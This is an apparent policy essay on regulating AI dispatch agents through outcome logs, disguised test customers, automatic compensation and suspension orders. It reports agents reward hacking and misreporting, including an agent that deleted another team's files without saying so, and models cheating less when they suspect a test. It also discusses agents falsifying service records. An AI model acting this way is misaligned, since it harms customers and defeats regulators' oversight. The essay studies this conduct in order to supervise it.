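For an AI agent, the basic record is a log of outcomes for each group. It should show when each request arrived, where it came from, what price and time the agent offered, whether the agent kept to them, and what happened to any complaint. It has to include requests that the agent refused or ignored. Ordinary software outside the agent should write the log, so that the agent can't edit it to make its record look better. The log will still miss people who have given up asking, so the regulator should compare the number of requests from each area with its population and investigate any area where requests are unusually low or falling.

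Test customers whose requests differ only in what makes a group expensive to serve can check whether the log is accurate. Manda and colleagues have shown that this is feasible on a very large scale when the test is a query on a website. Their samples of 30 per area would be too small to judge any one area, since with a true rate of 80% the result could easily be off by 14 percentage points. But the combined samples would be large enough to judge a company.

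Testing a transport service is more expensive. A rural test trip ties up a vehicle for two hours and may take it from a real passenger. Testers could request quotes and arrival times in large numbers and take only a few of the rides. The regulator could also text a random sample of real customers to ask whether the car came and when. These texts cost almost nothing and would expose an agent that marks trips as completed when nobody was picked up.

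Regulators also need access to records that the company would rather keep private. Ofcom can already demand information from some of the companies it regulates, but the penalties for withholding it can be small. It fined a pornography site £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). In November 2026 it fined Meta £596,700 over repeated errors in data about WhatsApp Business. *Ofcom Fines Meta £596,700 Over WhatsApp Business Data Errors* (Holloway, 2026) describes the fine as far smaller than the group's quarterly profit.

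Anyone can visit a website and see that it has no age check, so that company gained nothing by its silence. But neglect by a dispatch agent may be visible only in its operator's logs. If hiding the logs costs an operator £30,000 and the neglect they reveal would cost it £700,000, an operator with bad results will hide them. The simplest solution is to count every request without a recorded outcome as unserved.

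### Agents that cheat on tests

An agent with a target may find ways to meet it without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking and have begun to compare how often different models do it. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and did not report it.

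OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A regulator can't infer from these rates how often the same models would falsify a service record, because none of them was dispatching cars or answering complaints. But the spread between models suggests that if two companies installed agents under the same floor, with the same instructions, one might need far closer supervision than the other.

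Testing each model before a company is allowed to use it might not show how the model will behave in use, because models can behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a model often considered, during the institute's tests, that it might be under evaluation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%.

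Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results a good deal. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

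If a test can make an agent look better or worse than it is, regulators should rely mainly on what happens to real customers. They can check whether a car reached a farm, for example, regardless of what the agent believed at the time. Test customers are still useful because their requests go through the ordinary booking system among thousands of genuine ones, which makes them harder to recognise than laboratory tests. Their wording and timing should vary, or a capable agent may learn to identify them.

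Inspectors could also read the agent's working notes and messages. This can reveal why a village lost its service, but it is a poor way to measure how often this happens. NIST, the American standards agency, used an automated tool to search similar records for cheating and had people confirm each case it found, but still warned that it might have missed some.

### Compensation and remedies other than fines

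In the dispatch example, a penalty changes the agent's behaviour once it passes £28 per refused trip. A £30 penalty would deter the company equally whether it went to the passenger or the Treasury, but the passenger could put the money towards a taxi. British broadband companies already do something similar under a voluntary scheme that began in 2019. They pay customers automatically when a repair takes more than two working days, at a rate that was £8 a day when the scheme began.

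The payment has to be automatic. If people had to claim it, the agent would save money by neglecting the people least likely to claim, such as those who don't know the rule or struggle to write in English. But someone could then request trips in the hope of being refused. A limit on payments per household would reduce this abuse but not eliminate it.

Fast enforcement matters more for software than for post. A late delivery in April 2024 contributed to a fine in October 2025, 18 months later. A company might replace its agent several times in that period, so the version that caused the harm would no longer be in use. Monthly results and automatic payments would greatly shorten the delay between a failure and its consequences.

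Software also allows a remedy that Ofcom can't use on a postal network. If a new version of an agent drives service below the floor, the regulator could order the company to restore the last version that met it, or to put human dispatchers in charge until it fixes the problem. Suspending a system has a precedent in the US, where in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. An order suspending an agent should name the service level the company must reach before it can switch the agent back on, or the agent may return with the same fault.

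The prospect of a universal service obligation may have some effect on companies that have none. In October 2026 Ofcom warned parcel firms that it was considering "additional regulation" after customer satisfaction fell (Saker-Clark, 2026, *Postal operators must improve service or face further regulation, warns Ofcom*). Where the state pays for the service, it can withhold money until an independent test confirms delivery. The Connect America Fund shows why the state should not rely on the company's own certificate.

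### Laws that could carry the duty

Where a company already has a service obligation, the regulator mainly needs better records. In Britain, according to Ofcom's *Universal postal service order* (2020), the order describes the postal service but imposes no obligation by itself. Ofcom imposes the obligations through separate conditions on Royal Mail and other operators. A regulator with this structure could require new kinds of logs from an automated operator without changing the definition of the service.

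The European Union's AI Act treats some of the most important agents as high-risk, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide who qualifies for public benefits or dispatch emergency services. The Act's rules for these systems, which do not yet apply, require automatic logs and let authorities order a company to correct or withdraw a system. They do not set a minimum level of service, so a lender that managed its risks and documented its system properly could comply and still reject nearly everyone in a remote county. The high-risk list does not include ordinary parcel routing or ride-hailing.

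Some American rules come closer to measuring outcomes. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes most mortgage lenders report every application, including rejected ones, with the applicant's income and race and the property's location, which creates a record of outcomes by group. New York City's ride-hailing records omit requests that nobody answered, but the city has set a standard for how quickly large ride-hailing companies answer requests for wheelchair-accessible cars. This gives passengers who are costly to serve a minimum level of service.

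| Agent | Law that could carry the duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Postal routing in Britain | Postal Services Act and Ofcom's conditions | A next-day target for three island groups, and a local limit on long delays |
| Subsidised rural broadband in the US | Section 254 and the conditions attached to funding | Independent tests at each address before payment |
| Mortgage lending in the US | Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, Community Reinvestment Act | A minimum, such as a full review of each application |
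| Ride-hailing in New York | City licences and trip records | Records of unanswered requests, and a floor for thinly served areas |
| Credit and emergency dispatch in the EU | AI Act, together with laws on each service | A minimum level of service |
| General customer service | Consumer protection law | A deadline for a real answer, and logs that a regulator can inspect |

The US has no general substitute for these separate laws. The FCC's rule on digital discrimination covered only broadband, and a court has vacated it.

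Few regulators can order a company to restore an earlier version of its software because a small group of customers is getting poor service, and outside testers often have no clear right to pose as customers. Manda and colleagues had to send their queries through a pool of residential internet connections and keep adjusting to websites that try to block automated visitors. A provider that wanted to avoid scrutiny could block testers more aggressively or sue them for breaking its terms of use. A law that set a minimum standard of service for AI agents should therefore protect accredited testers, forbid companies from identifying or blocking them, and require companies to serve them exactly as they would serve anyone else at that address.
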